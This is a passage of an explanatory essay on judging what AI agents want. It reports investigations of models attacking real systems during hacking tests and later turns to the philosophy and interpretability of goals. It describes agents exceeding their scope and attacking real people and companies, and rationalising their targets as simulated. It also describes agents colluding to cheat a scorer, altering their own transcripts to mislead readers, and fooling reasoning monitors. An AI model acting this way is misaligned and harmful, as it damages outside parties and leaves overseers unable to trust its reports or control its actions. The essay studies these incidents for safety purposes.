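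Harming the maintainer did not help Mythos 5 get the flag, so the harm was at most a side effect. Whether the model intended it obliquely, in Ashton's sense, depends on whether it expected a real person to suffer. The record was unclear on this, because the model's written reasoning called the people it targeted "personas", meaning characters invented for the exercise. In August the institute could not yet say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

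### Telling the model that its target was real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the institute tried to settle the question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run with different information. When an agent's text grows too long for the model to take in, software replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and reworded the parts that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

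From each edited summary, the researchers either let the model continue, with another program imitating the internet, or paused it and asked about the situation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still carried on attacking. With all 16 additions, it prepared or attempted an attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, that fell to three of 25.

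Mythos 5 usually gave up the attack when the summary forbade it, but not when the summary merely made clear who would be harmed. These results count against the simplest excuse for the model, which is that it attacked only because it thought the maintainer was an invented character. If that were the reason, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. The effect of forbidding the attack also suggests that the model was not pursuing it for its own sake.

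However, the replays do not show that Mythos 5 had the harm in mind when it acted. It gave its answers in runs where it was asked about harm, and a question can lead a model to work out something it had not considered. The written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model, so many of these attacks may reflect carelessness rather than a decision to accept the harm. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person, but only three showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real.

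*An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports a different result from a similar experiment on another incident. In that incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Its prompt had wrongly stated that it had no internet access. Adding realistic details, such as genuine-looking certificates, raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from 11 to 88 per cent at one point in the run. The model acted outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time with or without these details. But when Anthropic inserted a line stating that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original route every time, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

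Timing may explain part of the difference. Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came just before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. In the UK replays, the facts about the maintainer were in a summary, and the model took many more turns after that. Losing track of a fact during a task is dangerous, but it is a different problem from keeping track of the fact and ignoring it.

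### Bad reasons that all pointed the same way

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined how Mythos 5 defended its belief that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers keep such files. In 34 per cent, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial.

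The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of these reasons than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", favouring a conclusion because it would allow the task to continue.

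Another possible explanation is that the model has learned from many exercises that everything in them is staged, so it misreads evidence in the same direction whatever its goal. Researchers could test this by designing an exercise in which only real companies are in scope. If the model then found bad reasons for calling a simulated company real, its task would be shaping its judgement, but if it still called everything simulated, an expectation from training would be the better explanation.

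Anthropic's study of the package incident shows at least that Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated only about 1 per cent that way. When researchers asked the model partway through the run whether it might be causing real harm, it said this was possible in 13 per cent of answers, and in 27 per cent when they presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

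That result makes the model's answers harder to trust, since they depended partly on who it thought would see them. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company now says it should not have made such a strong claim about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

### What the activations added

For the package incident, Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not expressed. It used NLAs and a simpler tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the lens detected activations associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of tokens, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control. The NLA descriptions gave a stronger hint of doubt, because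 they described something as real for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called its environment simulated, although the nearby text did not raise the question.

Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves and only weak evidence of a hidden doubt. NLAs often invent details, and Anthropic does not report how often similar descriptions appear for comparable passages where the question of simulation did not arise. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one description, a real payment page had loaded, which could mean that the page worked properly, not that the model had judged it to be outside the simulation.

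The NLA also described Mythos 5 as rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers in which it had called its actions harmless. Some descriptions referred to "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and would probably have continued afterwards. The NLA may have summarised that text rather than revealed a motive behind it.

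The main conclusions about Mythos 5 therefore rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Conclusion | Behaviour | Written reasoning and answers | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was trying to complete its exercise | Its actions served the exercise, and a ban usually stopped the attack | It described its targets as part of the exercise | None reported |
| Learning that the target was real did not reliably stop it | It continued in 25 of 25 UK replays, but one blunt statement stopped the original plan in the package incident | It admitted the harm when asked, in runs where it would otherwise attack | None reported |
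| It could recognise signs of a real target | No direct evidence | Fresh copies judged 79 per cent of the results real | Weak signs of unspoken doubt |
| Its reasoning favoured continuing | No direct evidence | Its invalid reasons all supported continuing | Weak signs of rationalisation |

### Similar attacks with different causes

Anthropic's assessment covers three other models that attacked outside systems. Anthropic examined one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth. The other two seem to have had different reasons from Mythos 5. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. It wrote that the company's website was real and attacked it anyway. When asked whether it had permission, it answered yes in 75 per cent of cases, usually assuming that the company had some arrangement with the organisers.

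Replays indicate that a false belief about permission explains this attack better than a false belief about reality. In the unmodified run, Opus 4.7 acted against the website about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a record of the company's long history made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23 per cent, and nearly all of what remained was just reading pages or data. A more forceful note in the user's message stopped the behaviour completely.

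An internal research model lost access to its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that this internet was a replica, and broke into neighbouring systems. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so the original stop is weaker evidence than it appears that the model wanted to avoid real harm.

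In another replay, researchers told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. The model had probably attacked because it was trying to finish the task and saw no permitted way to stop. An investigator who read only the record of its break-ins could easily have concluded that it was determined to attack.

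### The Hugging Face break-in

Investigators could not run such experiments on the main model in the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a scientist from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. The scientist, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat through an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 joined the attack.

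The investigators inferred that the agents wanted to get credit on the test. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On this account, the break-in was an instrumental goal, like the coffee robot's goal of preventing its own shutdown.

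No evidence from model internals supported this inference. Henry (2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*) searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations, interpretability or mechanistic methods. OpenAI describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. METR reports that its investigators could not query this model, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers could not either. The investigators therefore relied on what the agents had done and written, including about 1,300 transcripts and the message board.

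The size of the record makes the general motive convincing. Hundreds of agents worked on the same problem for days, and many of their messages were meant to help other agents cheat, so these messages are less likely to be excuses written for a supervisor. But the agents also researched how to alter their own transcripts, because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

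The agents' attempts to alter their records are themselves evidence of intent. The loan model's critical language may have been a habit, but these agents acted because they expected somebody to read the records, so they were trying to influence what the reader would conclude.

It is less clear from the record why the agents wanted the credit. They may have valued a high score for its own sake or treated the scorer's approval as part of their task. Some may have followed suggestions on the message board. Højmark and colleagues' method of changing a model's beliefs about its grader could help distinguish these explanations, but only if researchers can retrain and run the model.

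### The limits of written reasoning

Written reasoning remains one of investigators' most useful sources. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the UK incident without it. According to OpenAI's report, which Henry quotes, the company's system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in if it had been running.

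Such monitoring can fail even when a model writes at length. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the package incident because they too accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated.

Models may also leave out things that matter in what they write, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own investigation. If a model's text contains no plan, that is therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

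Training could accidentally make the problem worse. If a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning, the model could avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcuts or by leaving them out of the text. Developers might then see fewer shortcuts in the reasoning and think the model had improved, even if it used as many as before.

Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios similar to the UK incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60 per cent of runs, whereas the later Claude models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in at most 1 per cent. When Mythos 5 did not try, it mostly cited practical obstacles, while the later models mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

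This looks like a change in what the models were willing to do. However, the later models also suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned this suspicion in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The models' written reasoning cannot settle this, because evidence from NLAs suggests that models can suspect a test without mentioning it.

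### Interpretability as a practical tool

Questions like this one are partly why interpretability researchers have paid more attention to immediate safety problems. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its shift from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on specific problems where it could measure progress. In a passage that Henry quotes, the team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The Hugging Face incident involved all three.

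The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests shows that the practical approach can be useful without an understanding of the whole network. Anthropic's researchers found that weakening a few directions could bring back some misaligned behaviour. Steering along random directions had no such effect, so general disruption does not explain the result. But the experiment did not uncover a secret plan. Even at its worst, the steered model behaved no worse than its predecessor, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles.

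Developers now need such evidence for claims about much more than one incident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

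The attacks on outside systems are a reason for caution about such claims. In its September assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic has since added an exercise with no permitted solution to its tests, but thinks other gaps probably remain. It has also signed an agreement giving METR access to its staff and transcripts for an independent investigation.

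## Is there a fact inside the network about what it wants?

The evidence from the UK test suggests that Mythos 5 was trying to complete its exercise. One could also say that it was trying to get the flag, follow its instructions or do whatever had earned a reward in training. All these descriptions fit the record, and it is not obvious that one of them must be the right one.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score for goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has on its own. Their reasons are that people can describe a goal at any level of detail, that different systems can realise the same goal in different ways, and that part of what a goal is about may lie outside the agent.

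### Goals at different levels of detail

MacDermott and colleagues explain their measure using a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese. The mouse may want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that satisfies its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now, or only to stop other animals from eating it. Rajcic and Søgaard treat a goal as a list of statements that have to be true for the agent to succeed, and anyone can add to the list. For example, a tennis player may want to win, or to win in under two hours. Telling such goals apart requires precise definitions, which Rajcic and Søgaard consider impractical beyond toy examples.

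Experiments can answer many of these questions. If someone swaps the cheese for a fresh piece and the mouse still goes after it, the mouse did not want only the original piece. No number of experiments can rule out every longer list, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a description of a goal is never completely precise. But an investigator who finds that a mouse prefers cheese to bread has learned something about the mouse, even without knowing which kind of cheese it likes best.

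Some environments make the goal impossible to detect. In a maze without cheese, no move is better than any other for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese may look the same as one that wanders at random. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, we can't tell from the mouse's route whether it wants to be swallowed. Rajcic and Søgaard regard these as technical problems that a better definition could solve. An investigator can also avoid them by testing the mouse where the supposed goal makes some moves better than others.

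The calculation becomes much harder with two mice. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just can't smell the cheese, and a model of each mouse must include its model of the other. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such calculations soon become intractable. They acknowledge that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent, because the method may be inadequate.

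A score can also depend on the investigator's choices and still be objective in an important sense. MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives the same result for any two investigators who agree on the goal, the environment and the available actions. They choose which goal to test, but how well that goal predicts the mouse's moves is outside their control.

### Different networks with the same goal

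Philosophers call it multiple realisation when different physical or computational arrangements do the same job. Rajcic and Søgaard tested what this means for probes by training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to sort points into two groups, but the points came from different probability distributions. A straight boundary could separate the groups in both tasks, so a linear network could learn either one.

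They then used another classifier to predict, from each network's raw weights, which task the network had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, neither linear nor nonlinear classifiers did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode their goals directly.

This conclusion does not follow, as a made-up example shows. A network multiplies a number x by a weight a and then by a weight b, and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. Some of these networks have learned to output "yes" when x is positive, and others when x is negative.

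| a | b | Final number when x is 1 | Answers "yes" to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Positive numbers |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | Positive numbers |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | Negative numbers |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | Negative numbers |

No linear classifier can separate the two kinds of network using a and b, because the kind depends on whether the two weights have the same sign. The weights still contain the answer, since anyone can tell the networks apart by running them on a single number. A nonlinear classifier could learn to multiply the two weights together, but larger networks combine their weights in far more complicated ways, and 1,000 examples may be too few to learn from.

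Rajcic and Søgaard accept that their classifiers' limitations may explain the failure, but they favour the explanation that goals are not directly encoded. They do not report whether a network trained on one task failed at the other. If the same boundary solved both tasks, there may have been little difference for the classifiers to detect.

The experiment shows even less about activations. In the network with two weights of −1, the number between the two multiplications is negative whenever the answer is "yes". A probe trained on this network would learn that rule and work perfectly there, but it would be wrong every time on the network with two weights of 1, which does the same task. Because of multiple realisation, researchers may have to train new probes for every separately trained model. Versions of a single model are probably easier to compare, which may be why Xu and Rivera's classifier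 still worked on models trained on a different set of maths problems.

Causal experiments do not require networks to resemble one another either. Reversing the sign of the middle number reverses the answer in all four networks. Researchers made the Sokoban network solve a larger puzzle by strengthening its copying weights, and this did not depend on other networks storing their plans in the same way. Multiple realisation causes more trouble when it happens within one network. The maze agent tracked the cheese's location in several parts of its network, so editing one of them gave only partial control.

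A goal may also have no representation of its own. El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity in mice that tracked the animals' progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this as evidence that the mice could reach a goal without explicitly representing it. If a network worked like this, or like the CartPole machine that balances its pole by fixed rules, a probe for the goal itself might find nothing.

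### Goals that depend on the outside world

A mouse may have learned to search for cheese while registering only that it is looking for something yellow. An astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus, even if she does not know they are the same. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that in both cases the agent's internal states do not completely encode its goal.

Philosophers call the general view externalism. Chalmers explains it with Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where a different substance looks and behaves just like water. A person there could have the same internal structure as someone on Earth, but would have beliefs about that substance instead of water. If externalism is right, even a complete record of the weights and activations may not be enough to determine what the network's states are about.

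Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with this. Investigators can include facts about the environment in their evidence. They can limit themselves to narrow content, which depends only on the system's internal states. As a compromise, they can use environmental facts where available and otherwise fall back on descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". For the mouse, an investigator might record the goal as "the yellow thing ahead" and note separately that the yellow things in its training were cheese.

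Researchers can find and change the internal state that guides an agent even if the content of that state depends on things outside the agent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries information, from its content, which is what the information is about. The vehicle of the mouse's goal can be entirely inside its brain even though the content involves cheese. Researchers could find and alter the vehicle first, then study the mouse's training to learn more about the content.

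### Is a successful prediction enough?

Interpretationists can accept much of what Rajcic and Søgaard say and still hold that AI systems want things. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Dennett's intentional stance belongs to this tradition. Interpretationism does not require a system to be conscious, and it allows very simple creatures to have these attitudes.

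Lederman and Mahowald apply it to a puzzle about whether language models only pass on what people have written, as a photocopier does. That idea is hard to reconcile with cases in which a model seems to invent a name and use it to refer to something new. These cases have a simple explanation if the model can intend to refer to something.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a language agent, which combines a language model with a written memory. The agent has many separate conversations over a day, and a Valentine's Day party gradually takes shape. Little besides the goal of holding a successful party connects these conversations or explains how the party came about. The agent may also satisfy people who want evidence of an internal state, because the best candidate for its desire is a sentence in its memory that begins "You desire that".

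People are quick to see goals where there are none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses a classic experiment in which viewers described moving triangles and circles as chasing, fighting and escaping. Interpretationists can answer that they judge a goal by how well it explains behaviour, not by how readily it comes to mind. But if two goals explain the behaviour equally well, interpretationists may have to accept that neither is the only correct one.

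Representationalists think there can be a fact about what a system wants beyond how it behaves. Suppose one delivery robot stores a bakery's address and searches for a route, while another looks up every move in a table compiled by recording the first robot. In the situations the table covers, they make the same moves. Someone who judges only by these moves would say that both robots want to get to the bakery, but a representationalist would say that the second does not, because it has no internal state that represents the bakery and guides its moves.

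The difference between the robots matters to an engineer, even if people never agree on whether the second one has a "goal". The engineer can send the first robot to the chemist by changing one address, but the second robot needs a new table. If a street closes and the table has no entry for the closure, only the first robot can find another route. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both internal representations and dispositions to act, which is sensible if either kind of evidence can mislead.

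Chalmers thinks that arguments over which states are really beliefs are at least partly about the word, since several different notions are close to the ordinary one. His generalised attitudes, which do not require a mind, let researchers study goals without settling those arguments. A later work, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Chalmers argues there that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than the model. If so, a goal given in a prompt belongs to one such entity, while a goal learned in training may appear in every entity the model supports.

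*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also defends a modest position. It finds no decisive argument against attributing any mental states to language models. It treats people's habit of attributing beliefs and desires to these models as some evidence that the models have them, though other evidence could outweigh it. The paper recommends more caution about consciousness, which is a more demanding claim.

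Rajcic and Søgaard would keep measures of goal-directedness, but they ask researchers to state the assumptions behind them and use them only where those assumptions are reasonable. As an alternative, they recommend realistic simulations with several agents, in which researchers can observe features such as persistence without attributing intentions. They acknowledge that such simulations may become outdated as people use agents in new ways. Researchers would also need some account of why an agent persisted before they could predict what it would do in a situation they had not simulated.

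### Does a language model have intentions of its own?

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models lack the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires. The argument depends on intentionality. Philosophers use this term for any state that is about something, not only an intention to act. A thermometer that displays 22°C seems to be about the temperature, but only because people read it that way. Keshet calls this derived intentionality. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. A person's thought that there is a dog in the yard has intrinsic intentionality, because it means something to that person.

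Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments, and that making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own. He says language models lack both. They learn statistical patterns in text, and software then picks each token at random from a probability distribution rather than choosing it for a reason. The argument also applies to models that reason in writing, because they produce the reasoning by the same process. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems.

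Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it does in combination with other states. If a network has a state that settles what to do, guides the search for ways to do it and rules out conflicting options, a functionalist can call that state an intention, whatever the network is made of.

Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. This is a good reply to someone who looks only at behaviour, but functionalists also care about how a system's internal states affect one another. Keshet maintains that even the right internal organisation is not enough without intrinsic meaning, which functionalists deny.

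Some of the technical arguments are also weaker than they look. Keshet says that training does not involve sampling. This is true when a model learns to predict existing text, but reinforcement learning trains models on answers they have generated. Random selection at the last step does not rule out a plan at an earlier step. Claude's features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the line that ended with the word, and changing them changed the line. Software can also remove the randomness by always picking the highest-scoring token. None of this shows that the plan meant anything to Claude, and it is unclear what experiment could show that.

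The answer matters for deciding whom to blame or punish, but much less for predicting what an agent will do. Freire and colleagues use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, without implying that it has human-like intentions or moral responsibility. If an agent broke into one company's servers to improve its test score, an investigator could agree with Keshet completely and still expect the agent to do the same to another company.

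### Several explanations of the same network

Looking inside a network does not guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several different circuits or algorithms can explain the same network equally well. (A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour.)

For example, Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on two pairs of items. It had to answer "yes" if both pairs matched or if neither did, and "no" if only one pair matched. One possible algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Another checks only the left pair and works out the answer from there in one step. When the researchers allowed complicated mappings between network and algorithm, both algorithms fitted almost perfectly at every layer. With only linear mappings, both fitted much less well at the third layer.

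The second algorithm may be a less detailed description of the first, in which case the two are compatible. Williams and colleagues argue that complex systems generally have no single correct division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and the best level depends on what they want to explain.

Competing explanations therefore matter to an investigator of goals only if they imply different goals. Suppose one explanation of a delivery robot is that it calculates the lengths of two routes and takes the shorter one, and another is that it calculates only the difference between the two lengths. On both explanations, the robot is trying to take the shorter route. By contrast, "move right" and "move to the wall" are explanations of the CoinRun agent that imply different goals.

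Flexible matchings are a more serious problem, because they can fit an algorithm even to an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that researchers can reduce this risk by checking whether a simple matching fits the trained network but not an untrained one. In a language model with 410 million parameters, linear matchings came close to a perfect fit only when the model was fully trained.

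Researchers can also test the matching on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect matching exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned matching would work on other examples.

### From observations to mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proposed principles for deciding what conclusions an observation of a network can support. They drew the principles partly from neuroscience, where researchers had faced similar problems for decades. The table applies them to a made-up case in which a probe finds a signal for an approaching deadline in an agent's activations.

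| Question | What an investigator could do |
|---|---|
| How much does the result depend on the measurement? | Repeat it with other probes and other ways of patching |
| Is the signal the right thing to study? | Compare single units, features, circuits and patterns across many units |
| Does the network use the information? | Remove the signal and see whether the agent stops hurrying |
| What does the signal do? | Test whether it sets the agent's priorities or only makes its messages shorter |
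| How does it work with other parts? | Alter several parts separately and together |
| What stays the same elsewhere? | Repeat the study on other tasks and separately trained networks |

Showing that a part affects behaviour does not reveal what the part does. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing also disturbed circuits further along, so its effect did not show what the region itself contributed. In language models too, later parts sometimes make up for some of the loss when researchers remove an attention head.

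A study of mice shows why investigators may need to alter several parts at once. While a mouse waits to move, activity in both halves of its brain predicts which movement it will make. When researchers briefly silenced one half, the activity there quickly returned. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Either half could keep the preparation going and restore it in the other. Similar redundancy may explain why patching a single layer never changed the grid agent's step.

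The last question in the table offers a partial answer to Rajcic and Søgaard. Hu and colleagues cite research finding that a language model's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, even though different components carried it out. If several networks pursue a goal in different ways, researchers may still find something in common by describing the computation more abstractly.

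Hu and colleagues do not test whether researchers who follow the principles reach more reliable conclusions, and they do not say how much evidence is enough. They also write about mechanisms in general, so researchers could answer all six questions about the deadline signal and still disagree about whether the agent "wants" to be on time.

### Which disagreements matter in practice?

Two descriptions of a goal differ in practice if they predict different actions in some possible situation. For example, "find cheese" and "find something yellow" predict different actions when a mouse is in a maze with white cheese at one end and a yellow sponge at the other. If the mouse has already learned what both are and goes to the sponge, "find something yellow" is the better description. The same test would show whether an AI agent trained on pictures of yellow cheese will fail when the cheese is white.

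"Travel to the Evening Star" and "travel to Venus" predict the same routes, because the Evening Star is Venus. The astronaut's reaction to a message that Venus is out of reach may still depend on whether she knows that it is the Evening Star. An investigator can test whether she believes this. Once the investigator knows her destination and her beliefs, both descriptions of her goal predict the same behavior.

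It can be hard to tell in advance which kind of disagreement it is. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "move right" could have looked like two descriptions of the same goal until someone moved the coin.
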